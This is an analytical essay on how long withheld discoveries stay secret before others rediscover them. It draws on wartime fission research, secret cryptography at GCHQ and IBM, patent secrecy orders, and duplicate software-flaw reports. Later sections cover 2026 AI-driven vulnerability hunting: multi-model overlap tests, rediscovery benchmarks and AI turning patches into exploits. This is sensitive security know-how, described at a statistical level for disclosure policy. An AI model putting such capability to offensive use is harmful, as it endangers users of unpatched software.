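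### Uranium, 1939 to 1946

Early in 1939 physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction could follow. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933 and wanted his colleagues to keep their findings on this secret. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs the attempt from letters and interviews. Szilard, Enrico Fermi and others at Columbia University in New York had found the extra neutrons by mid-March, and they sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March. A few days later Szilard persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to delay publication. By then Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had published the same finding in *Nature*.

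Szilard argued that the exact number of neutrons was still unpublished and worth protecting, and several British and American physicists agreed to cooperate. Joliot's group refused in early April, partly because they could not believe that everyone would keep to such a pact, and Columbia released its papers. Only these two groups were doing that kind of experiment, though both had thought that laboratories everywhere were after the result. They overestimated their competition, as the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's study did, but a single competitor was enough to make secrecy fail.

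Publication did have a downside. The Paris group's estimate of the number of neutrons, which appeared on 22 April, convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about uranium.

Szilard then withheld his own paper, finished in February 1940, which calculated that a nuclear reactor would probably work. Germany already had much the same result. Werner Heisenberg had written a secret report on the subject in December 1939, and he completed another on 29 February. Walker (2005), in *Eine Waffenschmiede?*, notes that most of what Heisenberg needed was already in print. Weart credits French and Soviet physicists with reaching the same conclusion in those months. Szilard's result therefore had no shelf life with respect to Germany, and nobody at Columbia could have known that.

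The paper with the most serious implications came from Louis Turner, a Princeton physicist. In late May 1940 he sent Szilard a manuscript arguing that a working reactor would turn uranium-238, the common form of uranium, into a new element, later named plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Szilard persuaded Turner to have the *Physical Review* delay the paper, and it came out only in 1946. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a physicist in Berlin, set out the same idea about seven weeks after Turner in a secret report dated 17 July, *Die Möglichkeit der Energiegewinnung aus 238 U* (1940). He had not seen Turner's manuscript and, by Walker's account, built on published papers.

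In between, on 15 June, the *Physical Review* published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step of Turner's process without seeing what it had to do with fission. Whether or not the issue reached Berlin in time to help von Weizsäcker, the letter shows how hard it was to keep a conclusion secret when people outside the agreement were publishing parts of it. Protests against its publication, some from as far away as Britain, helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a committee that screened American papers on fission before publication.

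Germany had the idea but made little use of it. Walker writes that von Weizsäcker turned to other theoretical problems after the report. He did understand what plutonium could do, as a draft patent application from 1941, described in Physics World, shows. Popp, de Klerk and Reed estimate that Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a coordinated and aggressive project by about the middle of 1940. Von Weizsäcker's report arrived just before that deadline, and no such project followed. Withholding Turner's paper had not kept the idea from the country that Szilard feared most. It may have kept the idea from others, but nobody can know when they would have rediscovered it.

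The American papers stayed in the journal's files for years. *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, 1946) reported evidence of the new element in a letter that the *Physical Review* had received on 28 January 1941. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reproduces the correspondence from the spring of 1946 in which the journal's editor, John Tate, asked whether to release 18 withheld letters and articles. Tate judged that the letters contained nothing not already indicated in the Smyth report, the official account of the bomb project that the US government had published within days of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The letters therefore stayed secret for about eight months after their contents became public.

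Seven weeks is far shorter than a custodian would expect from the starting rates. At 15 per cent a year, the top of the range for results that several teams are pursuing, the chance of rediscovery within seven weeks is only about 2 per cent. One such case could be bad luck. But the neutron finding and the reactor calculation were also rediscovered, all three within about fifteen months, so 15 per cent was plainly too low for fission research on the eve of a world war.

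### The graphite measurement

The kind of reactor physicists had in mind needed a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite was easier to obtain than heavy water, the other candidate. In April 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured the absorption in graphite at Columbia and found it very small. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but he gave in after George Pegram, who oversaw the physicists' work, sided with Szilard.

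In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made a measurement in Heidelberg similar to the one Columbia withheld, and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. Germany went on to rely on heavy water and never had enough of it. Weart writes that the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed" if Columbia had published. On that reading, withholding the result was valuable because a rival measured the same quantity and got it wrong.

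*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) uses the German reports to describe a partial and independent rediscovery of the Columbia result. In April 1941, a year after the Columbia measurement and three months after Bothe's experiment, Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen showed that impurities in the graphite could account for part of the absorption. His finding made no difference to the German project. Bothe apparently never learned of it directly, because the German army passed reports only to those it thought needed them. When the army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the impurities but judged that nobody could make purer carbon in practice.

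Park and colleagues think the army acted reasonably. German industry had no suitable raw material, and the steel mills needed what coke there was. American manufacturers had also told Szilard that they could not do much better, and the Columbia figure of April 1940 was too favourable, almost certainly because of errors in the experiment. The situation in the United States changed because physicists found an unusually pure raw material in Pennsylvania in the winter of 1941–42, and processing it received the highest wartime priority.

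This argument is good for 1942 but weaker for the two years before. A favourable American figure published in the spring of 1940 would have given German physicists a reason to distrust Bothe's result while the army was still interested. But they would still have needed purer graphite than they could get, so the secrecy probably achieved less than Weart supposed. Anyone withholding a finding should consider what outsiders could do with it as well as when they will have it. The army's restrictions also slowed its own scientists, which is a reason to expect a secret rival programme to achieve somewhat less than its talent would suggest.

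### Codes and ciphers

GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography several years before anyone published it. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key. In a public-key system, the recipient announces a key that anyone can use to encrypt a message, but only the recipient can decrypt it. James Ellis, who worked in GCHQ's communications-security branch, describes the discovery in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*. He had thought such a system was obviously impossible and so not worth looking for. Then he came across a wartime report from Bell Telephone, the American telephone company, that described a way to mask speech on a telephone line without a shared key. Once he asked whether ordinary encryption could do the same, the proof that it was possible in principle "took only a few minutes". His internal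 report is dated January 1970.

It took almost four more years to make the idea practical. Clifford Cocks, a colleague who knew more number theory, described a workable method in a report of 20 November 1973. Malcolm Williamson added another in January 1974 and later thought of a simpler way for two people to agree on a key, which he wrote up in August 1976.

Outside GCHQ, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman presented the general idea at a conference in June 1976, six years and five months after Ellis's report. Their paper of November 1976 contained essentially Williamson's key-exchange method. By the dates on the papers, Williamson was three months ahead, although Ellis says that Williamson had the idea much earlier. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published the RSA cipher, of which Cocks's method is a special case, in a memorandum of 4 April 1977, three years and four months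 after Cocks.

The two groups seem to have worked independently. The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* states that Diffie and Hellman did not know of the British work. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, Diffie accepts that GCHQ made the discovery in parallel. Schneier reports in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that experts believe the British claims.

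GCHQ acknowledged its discovery only in 1997. By then the method had been public for two decades, so for most of that time the agency was protecting little more than the fact that it had been first. The secret group also did not stay ahead for long. Ellis concedes that nobody inside had anticipated one major class of public-key schemes, which Hellman and Ralph Merkle introduced, although those schemes turned out to be weak. The secret was valuable in the years before 1976, when it was protected largely by the belief that such a method was impossible. Anyone withholding a result of that kind has to guard the fact that an answer exists as carefully as the answer itself, because a competent outsider who hears of it may need very little more.

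The longest gap in the record also comes from cryptography. In the early 1970s a team at IBM designed a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. Coppersmith (1994) reveals in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that by 1974 the team knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers, which its later discoverers called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and tracks how the difference passes through the cipher. The team strengthened DES against this attack. After talks with the National Security Agency, the American counterpart of GCHQ, IBM kept the design criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack and weakened the US lead over other countries in cryptography.

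Outsiders rediscovered the method in stages between 1988 and 1990. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. Shamir and Eli Biham began work on the method that year, and in 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES without explaining it. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990 in an attack on a newer version of FEAL. Biham and Shamir (1990) followed in July with a general treatment, *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*. Their method could break a version of DES with eight rounds of scrambling in minutes on a personal computer, but the full DES has sixteen rounds.

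IBM's secret thus lasted about sixteen years, and nearly everyone who helped end it did so within a two-year span, much as in Whitty's cases of an unlocking idea. Ellis mentions how much academic work on cryptography followed Diffie and Hellman's paper, so outsiders who might discover IBM's secret were few in 1974 but many by 1988. One of them, Shamir, had also helped end GCHQ's secret. DES was also public, and researchers recovered several of the hidden criteria by studying it, which shows that a product built with a withheld finding can contain clues to it.

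The secrecy achieved what IBM and the agency wanted but did some harm to everyone else. DES held up well against the attack, while designers who didn't know about the attack, such as FEAL's, kept producing ciphers that it could break. Many people also suspected that IBM was silent because DES contained a hidden weakness.

### Newcomers with a known target

Most of these gaps include years in which nobody outside was trying. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, began an experiment that measured only the time people need once they start. It asked a few new physics PhDs, with no weapons experience and no access to secret documents, to design a nuclear weapon on paper. The laboratory named this the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country that might want a bomb. The physicists took about two and a half years, and roughly three person-years of work,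 to produce a design that the laboratory's experts judged credible.

Unlike Turner and Ellis, the newcomers knew that the problem had a solution. Much of the underlying physics had also become public since 1945. But they were a tiny group with little support, and a determined government could have assigned hundreds of people. For a custodian, the experiment suggests that a very small team of outsiders may be able to reproduce a result in two or three years if they know it exists and have most of the background. It doesn't show how long it will be before such a team starts.

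### Whole communities cut off

Single cases are weak evidence about typical science. Clancy describes two episodes in which politics kept large groups of scientists from reading each other's work, so each side's results were in effect withheld from the other.

During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. The economists Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger found that the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent. They also found that, judging by titles, an American paper before 1914 was about as similar to its closest counterparts in Germany and its allies as to those at home. The similarity to the German side declined with each year of the war and did not fully recover afterwards. Clancy interprets these results as showing that the two sides quickly began to work on different things instead of making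 the same discoveries in parallel.

The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied what happened when Soviet mathematics reached the United States after 1990. Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold had built whole subfields in Moscow. Americans had done much less in these subfields than the size of their profession would suggest. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer, while Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems.

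These episodes suggest that withholding a finding has two opposing effects on how soon others rediscover it. Close rivals keep working on the problem, when publication would have stopped them. But publication also attracts people who would otherwise never have taken up the subject, as the Paris paper of April 1939 did, and a withheld finding attracts nobody. The first effect matters more when several teams are already at work, and the second when the problem is obscure, in which case secrecy may leave the whole area empty for decades.

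The evidence has limits. Papers with similar titles probably share a topic, but their results can be entirely different. The war also changed what each side wanted from its scientists, so their subjects would have diverged even if the journals had arrived on time. American mathematicians cited far more Soviet work once they could read it, but Clancy doubts that the quality of American mathematics changed much, so they may not have been missing much that they needed.

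US law lets the government order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, and the number of orders in force rose from 3,435 in mid-1951 to 6,149 at the end of 1958. The economist Daniel Gross studied more than 11,000 applications that the patent office made secret during the Second World War, and Gaétan de Rassenfosse and colleagues studied orders under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Both found that secret inventions had fewer follow-on inventions than comparable published ones. In the later study, the shortfall continued after the government lifted the orders.

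If outsiders had quickly reinvented what the secrecy orders covered, follow-on inventions should have appeared anyway. Part of the shortfall comes from counting citations, since someone who reinvents a secret device can't cite it. But De Rassenfosse and colleagues also compared the texts of patents, which should catch some of those reinventions, and still found fewer follow-on inventions. This supports the low starting rates for ordinary inventions. The duration of the orders doesn't indicate shelf life, because a national emergency declared in 1950 allowed them to continue without review until March 1979, even if outsiders already had the invention.

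### One year or five

The Pentagon asked a task force of the US Defense Science Board (1970) how long classified information could be expected to stay unknown to potential enemies. The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired the task force, and its members included Edward Teller, who had argued for secrecy alongside Szilard in March 1939. They replied that "one may guess" at about five years on average for tightly controlled information, and that nobody should rely on secrecy for more than one year where the information is vital. In their summary, they called even five years unlikely.

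The two figures can be reconciled. If secrets last five years on average and the risk is constant, they are lost at a continuous rate of 20 per cent a year. About 18 per cent would then be lost within the first year and half within three and a half years. Someone who can't accept a one-in-five chance of exposure should therefore not count on more than a year. The rate is higher than those from papers and patents, as expected, because it covers leaks as well as rediscovery.

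The task force reasoned that a reasonably sophisticated group can easily reproduce some kinds of technical information once it decides the effort is worthwhile. It noted that the Soviet Union had learned of the wartime bomb project very quickly despite extreme precautions, and that officials and journalists frequently disclosed classified material. It also noted that neither Britain nor China was "long delayed" in developing hydrogen weapons, although the United States and the Soviet Union had both guarded theirs at great expense.

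That last example is weaker than the task force made it sound. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, Britain in 1957 and China in 1967. Gaps of about five and fifteen years may be short to a historian of strategy, but many people responsible for keeping a secret would be satisfied with them. The task force was also arguing that the Pentagon should classify perhaps 90 per cent less, and a short estimate of how long secrets last supports that recommendation.

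*Security Classification of Information*, a guide to American practice, contrasts the task force's opinion with that of Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research. Bush said in 1948 that the claim that no secret keeps for long "flies in the face of the facts", and cited a method of detecting submarines that the United States had spent years developing and had successfully kept secret. The guide adds that how long a secret lasts depends on the kind of information and how fast the field is moving. It also depends on how many people know, because the chance of a leak grows at least in proportion to their number.

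The task force thought secrecy worked best for detailed drawings and manufacturing techniques, and worst for basic research results that any good laboratory can reach by itself. The graphite case fits this, since the physics was within reach of both sides but the material was not. The task force's experience suggests that a scientific predictor's finding would stay secret only briefly if it is a general principle, and longer if it is a long recipe full of particular choices.

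### Missing cases

Averaging the known cases underestimates how long secret discoveries last, because those that nobody has rediscovered mostly remain secret. Historians could date IBM's discovery only because Biham and Shamir's work removed the reason for silence. After Coppersmith told the story, Shamir challenged him to say that he had found no stronger attacks on DES since. According to *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, Coppersmith chose not to answer. If there was such an attack, it would have stayed secret longer than any recorded case, and lists of known cases would omit it.

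The people who kept famous secrets also tended to have strong rivals. Turner's paper is remembered because Germany had some of the world's best physicists and was at war, which also made rediscovery fast. A withheld result in a minor branch of chemistry has no rival of Heisenberg's caliber working on it, and historians will probably never write about it.

Espionage also distorts the record. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, but it relied on leaks for much of the work, so the gap doesn't show how long independent discovery would have taken. Soviet physicists were capable and had other clues, such as what Georgy Flerov inferred when American papers stopped appearing. A custodian who counts such a leak as rediscovery will overestimate how easily outsiders can find the answer and may neglect security.

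Rediscoveries can be secret too. Von Weizsäcker's report was classified, so an American guarding Turner's idea in 1941 would have believed it was safe. A rival may already have made a discovery that still looks secret, so some apparently long gaps are really short. This has the opposite effect to the missing cases, but only where a rival has its own reasons for silence.

| Withheld finding | Who withheld it | Who else found it | Gap | Independent? | What secrecy achieved |
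|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission releases neutrons | Columbia group, March 1939 | Joliot's group, March 1939 | None | Yes | Nothing, as Paris had published |
| A reactor should work | Szilard, February 1940 | Heisenberg, December 1939 | None | Yes, from the same literature | Nothing in Germany |
| Uranium-238 can yield a fissile element | Turner, May 1940 | Von Weizsäcker, July 1940 | 7 weeks | Yes, from the same literature | Little in Germany, which had the idea but made little use of it |
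| Graphite absorbs few neutrons | Anderson and Fermi, April 1940 | Hanle, April 1941, in part | 12 months | Yes | Disputed, probably modest |
| Public-key encryption is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months | Yes | A lead for GCHQ |
| A practical public-key cipher | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 4 months | Yes | A lead for GCHQ |
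| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Murphy, Biham and Shamir, by 1990 | About 16 years | Yes | A long American lead, while other ciphers stayed weak |

The five cases with a measurable gap add up to about 27 years of secrecy and five rediscoveries, which is one every 5.4 years, or 19 per cent a year. This is close to the task force's guess, but the match is no reason to trust either figure, because every case in the sample ended in rediscovery. Nobody knows how many secrets were never rediscovered. If there were one for each of the five cases, and each went twenty years without anyone outside finding it, the total would be five rediscoveries in 127 years, or 4 per cent a year, which is at the bottom of the range from the Protein Data Bank.

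The cases therefore support a range of durations more than a single rate, and how long a finding stays secret depends mostly on who else is looking. Where capable rivals are working from the same published papers, as in fission, a custodian should plan on weeks to a year and raise the top starting rate well above 15 per cent. Where outsiders are few or think the discovery impossible, secrets have lasted three to sixteen years, and the lower starting rates look about right. The experience of mathematicians divided by the Cold War suggests that an obscure result can remain unknown to outsiders for decades.

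## Software flaws found twice, before and after AI

Wartime physics and secret cryptography provide only five cases in which the gap between the first discovery and the second can be measured, while software provides hundreds. Anyone who finds a flaw that would let an outsider take control of a computer has to decide whether to keep it secret or report it. Intelligence agencies keep some flaws to use against their targets. Most other finders tell the software's maker, which usually keeps quiet until a fix is ready. Either way, someone is withholding a dangerous result and guessing how soon others will find it, much as a custodian does.

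Software flaws are also unusually easy to count. A flaw sits at a particular place in a particular program, so two reports of it are much easier to match than two theories about energy. Many software makers log each report with a date and a name, and link the records when a second person reports the same flaw. Researchers can therefore count the flaws that only one person reported, a comparison missing from Merton's lists. The US government has a practical interest in how often flaws are found twice. Its agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which flaws to keep secret and which to disclose, and there is less reason to keep a flaw secret if criminals will soon find it.

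### Two estimates from 2017

Two groups of researchers published estimates in 2017 of how often software flaws are found twice. Both estimates describe people searching with the tools of that time, so they are now mainly useful as a baseline.

Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* presented a RAND Corporation study of 207 software flaws from 2002 to 2016. A private research group had bought 4 per cent of them and found the rest itself. RAND, an American research institute, treated the group's collection as a stand-in for a government stockpile and checked how many of the flaws had since become public.

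RAND divided the 14 years into equal intervals. At the end of each one, it calculated the share of the group's secret flaws that others had found and disclosed, then removed those flaws before the next interval. The median share was 0.87 per cent for 90-day intervals and 5.7 per cent for one-year intervals. Over the full 14 years, the share was 40 per cent.

RAND also estimated how long a flaw stays secret, using a method from medical statistics that accounts for flaws still secret when the study ended. The average was 6.9 years. A quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

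These lifetimes are shorter than the 5.7 per cent figure implies. At a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years means losing 13 or 14 per cent of secrets a year, and losing a quarter in a year and a half means losing about 17 per cent a year. Part of the gap is probably due to the use of a median, which is little affected by the few years in which many flaws became public at once. RAND also recorded some flaws as killed by the group itself, which would shorten the lifetimes without any rediscovery. Still, a cautious custodian should start from the lifetimes, since the much-quoted 5.7 per cent may be less than half of the true yearly loss.

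*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) provided the other estimate, based on a count of duplicate reports in the records of four programs. In the revised version of October 2017, 340 of 2,679 serious flaws (12.7 per cent) had at least one duplicate. The share was 3.5 per cent for the encryption library OpenSSL, 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android. An earlier version gave shares about three percentage points higher for both browsers, partly because it counted some duplicates that Google's automatic testing had produced.

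Herr and colleagues thought RAND's yearly rate was too low, but the two studies measured different things. RAND's flaws came from specialists who wanted working attacks, while Herr and colleagues' set included every serious flaw that anyone reported, and easy flaws get reported most. RAND also counted a flaw as found again only if it became public. If a rival government had found the same flaw and kept quiet, RAND could not have known, and Ablon says comparing several private collections would have been better. Herr and colleagues counted a flaw as found again if any two parties had found it independently.

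The studies also differed in timing. Herr and colleagues could observe duplicates only between the first report and the public fix, because after that nobody has much reason to report the flaw. For both Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the duplicates came within a month. In Chrome, 6.9 per cent of flaws had a second finder after one month. At that pace the share would have reached nearly 60 per cent in a year, but it reached only about 10 per cent. Either fixes ended the count, or the easy flaws were found again early and only hard ones remained. RAND's stock would have contained many hard ones, because it included flaws that had already stayed secret for years.

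Official records miss some duplicates. The Heartbleed flaw sat in OpenSSL for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other in 2014, yet OpenSSL credits only the Google researcher. But some duplicates are not fully independent, because a published flaw draws other people to the same part of the code. The duplicate rate also depends on how serious the flaws are. In data that the company Bugcrowd gave to Herr and colleagues, 16.9 per cent of the most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1 and 25.8 per cent in the next two grades.

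### Duplicates within days

The common practice of giving software makers 90 days to fix a flaw assumes that nobody else is likely to find it in that time. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI's ability to find flaws, still cites RAND's estimate of 5.7 per cent for the risk of rediscovery, but it also describes a year in which the search for flaws changed greatly. Public records of new flaws in 2026 ran at 2.3 times the number for 2025. Among flaws whose age researchers could establish, severe ones at least ten years old turned up 6 to 11 times as often.

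Those old flaws show the risk of relying on a long history of secrecy. Ten years without a discovery is evidence only that a flaw was hard to find with the tools of those ten years. It is less certain how much of the surge is due to AI. Only 2.4 to 2.8 per cent of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder, but many people who use one probably don't say so.

In late April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, wrote to the open-source security mailing list oss-security that the projects were receiving a flood of reports from people using AI. Stanley was tempted to assume that others could easily find anything an AI had found, and to stop bothering with embargoes. Bachmeyer (2026) agreed in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, arguing that if a language model gives similar answers to people who ask similar questions, everyone should treat the flaws it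 finds as "already publicly known".

Clemens Lang, a maintainer, then said that independent groups were submitting duplicate reports within the embargo period. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior developer of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), replied that different groups were reporting the same kernel flaws within the few days it took to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, were reported more than once.

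The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now requires anyone who used AI to find a flaw to treat it as public, because such flaws surface "simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". The finder should still not post the reproducer, the code that triggers the flaw, but should offer it to maintainers privately. For flaws that qualify for secrecy, the developers will hold back a finished fix for at most seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

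The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a critical flaw in an online shop in April 2026 and learned that ten other people had reported it in roughly the previous six weeks. Anand asked how many more had found it without reporting it. The number is unknown, but the ten reports make it likely that there were some. However, Anand chose this single case because it was extreme, and Herr and colleagues had found a flaw with 11 duplicates before language models existed.

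A Linux flaw known as Dirty Frag shows how hard it can be to tell rediscovery from a leak. According to a timeline by Reconix, Hyunwoo Kim reported part of it to the kernel's security team on 30 April, and Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported the same part nine hours later. But a proposed fix had gone up on a public mailing list that same day, so Chen may have had a clue available. A week later, somebody outside the embargo published a working attack. The Decoder describes this as independent discovery, but *Re: Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (James, 2026) passes on a correction from the person who wrote at least one of the published attacks. That person had built it from the public fix and had no contact with anyone in the embargo. For a custodian, that attack counts as a leak by inference from clues, and it is not evidence of how easily others could have found the flaw unaided.

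However, ROI AI (2026), writing to the mailing list from a company's sales address, had seen little evidence that duplicates were common. It had sent about a dozen reports to one major project, and nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate. If a third of flaws get two reports each, a quarter of all reports are repeats, and the chance that a dozen reports include no repeat is about 3 per cent. So either that project has fewer duplicates than Samba, or its maintainers hadn't yet compared the reports. ROI AI also argued that duplicates are useful because they show which flaws to fix first.

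Maintainers' accounts have the same weakness as Merton's lists, because people remember duplicates more readily than flaws that only one person reported. Only Bagnall estimates the proportion of duplicates, and that figure, a third, is a guess. It is well over twice the 2017 figure of 12.7 per cent that Herr and colleagues found for serious flaws, but not far above Bugcrowd's 28 per cent for less serious ones, and Bagnall didn't separate the two. The change in speed is clearer. Only 20 of Android's 77 duplicated flaws had their second report in the same month as the first, whereas kernel developers now see duplicates within days.

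### Three models and 121 possible flaws

In November 2026 the security company Echo published a test in which different AI models seem to find mostly different flaws, whereas different searchers should keep finding the same ones if similar models give similar answers. Echo gave the same three open-source projects to three models: Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that all three used the same search framework and version of the code.

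The models produced 446 findings. Echo removed repeats, false alarms, behaviour the projects had documented and problems no attacker could reach, which left 121 distinct possible flaws. Of these, 100 (83 per cent) were found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three. The company's announcement, *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (IT Business Net, 2026), adds that all three models had originally agreed on eight findings, but the filtering removed seven of them.

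Echo sells a service that runs several models on a customer's code, so a small overlap helps its business. But other comparisons also found limited overlap. Markovic (2026), in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*, covers another vendor's report on AI security tools. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which has no product to sell, ran three generally available models once each on one piece of software. Its *AI Experiment Notes* reports that the models listed 15, 13 and 13 problems, and that the lists only partly matched.

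The same model can also report different flaws from one run to the next. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found that a single run of its search tool caught only about half of the flaws that several runs caught, and mostly the simpler ones. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) reports that when models found a flaw that the security company Snyk's own scanner had already identified, they found it in all five identical runs 85 per cent of the time. Nearly half of their other reports appeared in only one of the five runs.

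Many of Echo's 121 possible flaws may be mistaken or trivial, and mistakes tend to differ from one searcher to the next. Bagnall noticed this at Samba, where the invalid reports were "all invalid in their own ways". The overlap among real and serious flaws could therefore be larger than Echo's headline result suggests, although its seven discarded agreements show that models can also make the same mistakes.

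### Many searchers with small chances

Echo's headline result is also of limited use to the custodian because it measures how often three particular searchers all find the same flaw, while a secret is lost as soon as any one outsider finds it. If each of *n* searchers independently has a chance *p* of finding a given flaw, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. That is 63 per cent for 100 searchers with a 1 per cent chance each, and above 99.9 per cent for 200 searchers with a 5 per cent chance each.

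| Chance that one searcher finds the flaw | 10 searchers | 100 searchers | 200 searchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 16% | 83% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The last row is calculated from Echo's numbers. The three models made 143 finds, counting a flaw once for each model that found it. Of these, 100 were of flaws that only one model found, 40 were of flaws that exactly two found, and 3 were of the one flaw that all three found. For each find, two other models might have found the same flaw, which makes 286 opportunities. The other model succeeded in 46 of them, or 16 per cent. So even in a test famous for its lack of overlap, each further model had about a one in six chance of finding a flaw that one model had found. If ten outsiders each had that chance independently, there would be an 83 per cent chance that at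 least one of them would find the flaw.

Bagnall's duplicate rate of one third requires even less overlap between individual finders. If 40 other people look at Samba's code while a flaw is awaiting its fix, and each has a 1 per cent chance of finding it, the chance of a duplicate is 33 per cent. Maintainers would often see duplicates even though any two of those people would almost never find the same flaws.

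Searches are also now cheap enough that many people could plausibly run them. Echo's hunt cost about $22 with GLM-5.3, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $303 with Mythos. The cheapest model was the worst at judging which flaws an attacker could use, but it still found valid ones that Mythos missed.

The formula assumes that searchers are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Both assumptions are certainly false. For example, a hundred people who give the same model the same instructions are closer to one person searching a hundred times, and repeating a search adds less than bringing in a new searcher.

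*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check both. The researchers work for AISLE, a company whose AI system has found hundreds of flaws in well-known software. They took 95 of those flaws, all already public, and tested whether ten small, cheap models could find them again. Each model made four passes over the relevant files, then four more with background notes about the code.

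The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws in four passes. Four passes split among the four best models found 68 on average, so using different models helped only a little. A statistical analysis of the results confirmed that repeated passes by one model agree more than independent passes would.

The flaws differed far more than the models did. In the passes with background notes, 21 of the 95 flaws were found by every model and 11 by none. A typical pass found roughly 37 per cent of the flaws. If each flaw had had a 37 per cent chance of being found on each pass, 40 passes would almost certainly have found them all. Most of the flaws that every model found were in JavaScript or PHP code, and most of those that none found were in large C programs.

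AISLE's test makes rediscovery look easier than it is in practice, because AISLE told the models which files to search and their training data may have described these flaws. Rediscovery is less likely for flaws that only a leading model had found. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models the right files for six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none.

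Differences in how hard flaws are to find can greatly change the share that outsiders find. Suppose a searcher has, on average, a 5 per cent chance of finding a flaw, but the chance is 10 per cent for half of the flaws and 0.1 per cent for the other half. With 100 independent searchers, outsiders will find practically all of the easy flaws but only about 10 per cent of the hard ones. Overall, they will find about 55 per cent, compared with 99 per cent if every flaw had a 5 per cent chance. The kernel developers' experience and Echo's result can therefore both be true of the same software, because the duplicates are easy flaws and many of the flaws that only one model finds are hard.

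The kernel's rule is sensible for maintainers, who can't tell which reported flaws someone else has also found and kept secret, but it would be a poor estimate of any one flaw's shelf life. If a model finds a flaw on every attempt, other people have probably found it already, while a flaw that turned up once in many attempts may stay unknown for a good while, at least until a better model comes out.

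### From code to laboratories

A custodian of a scientific result can use the same formula, but the number of searchers will usually be much smaller. Everyone looking for flaws in the Linux kernel works on the same public code and gives the model much the same instruction. In science, somebody first has to think of the question, and two laboratories may use the same model for years without asking it the same one. Bachmeyer's argument about similar questions doesn't apply in that case. It applies best to dangers that specialists already worry about, because the question to ask is nearly as obvious as it is for code.

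Checking an answer is also much easier in software than in biology. Echo's models rated 45 per cent of the 121 possible flaws as high or critical, and only 26 per cent kept that rating after automatic testing, which confirmed more than 30 high-severity flaws within hours. A biologist with a similar list might need months of laboratory work to find out which candidates were real. An outsider may therefore have the right answer from a model without knowing it is right, which protects a secret in biology more than in software.

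The largest difference between software flaws and other withheld findings is that people can fix software. An embargo makes sense because it has a natural end, after which the flaw no longer harms anyone who has installed the fix. If the shelf life of flaws falls, maintainers can work faster and publish sooner, as the kernel's developers have chosen to do. But in the disclosures that Lbath and colleagues examined, the median time from report to fix has stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016, so a flaw that someone else finds within days can remain open for months. A fact about chemistry or disease has no such fix. Whoever withholds it can only help to build defences, which may take years, and a short shelf life is not in itself a reason to publish early.

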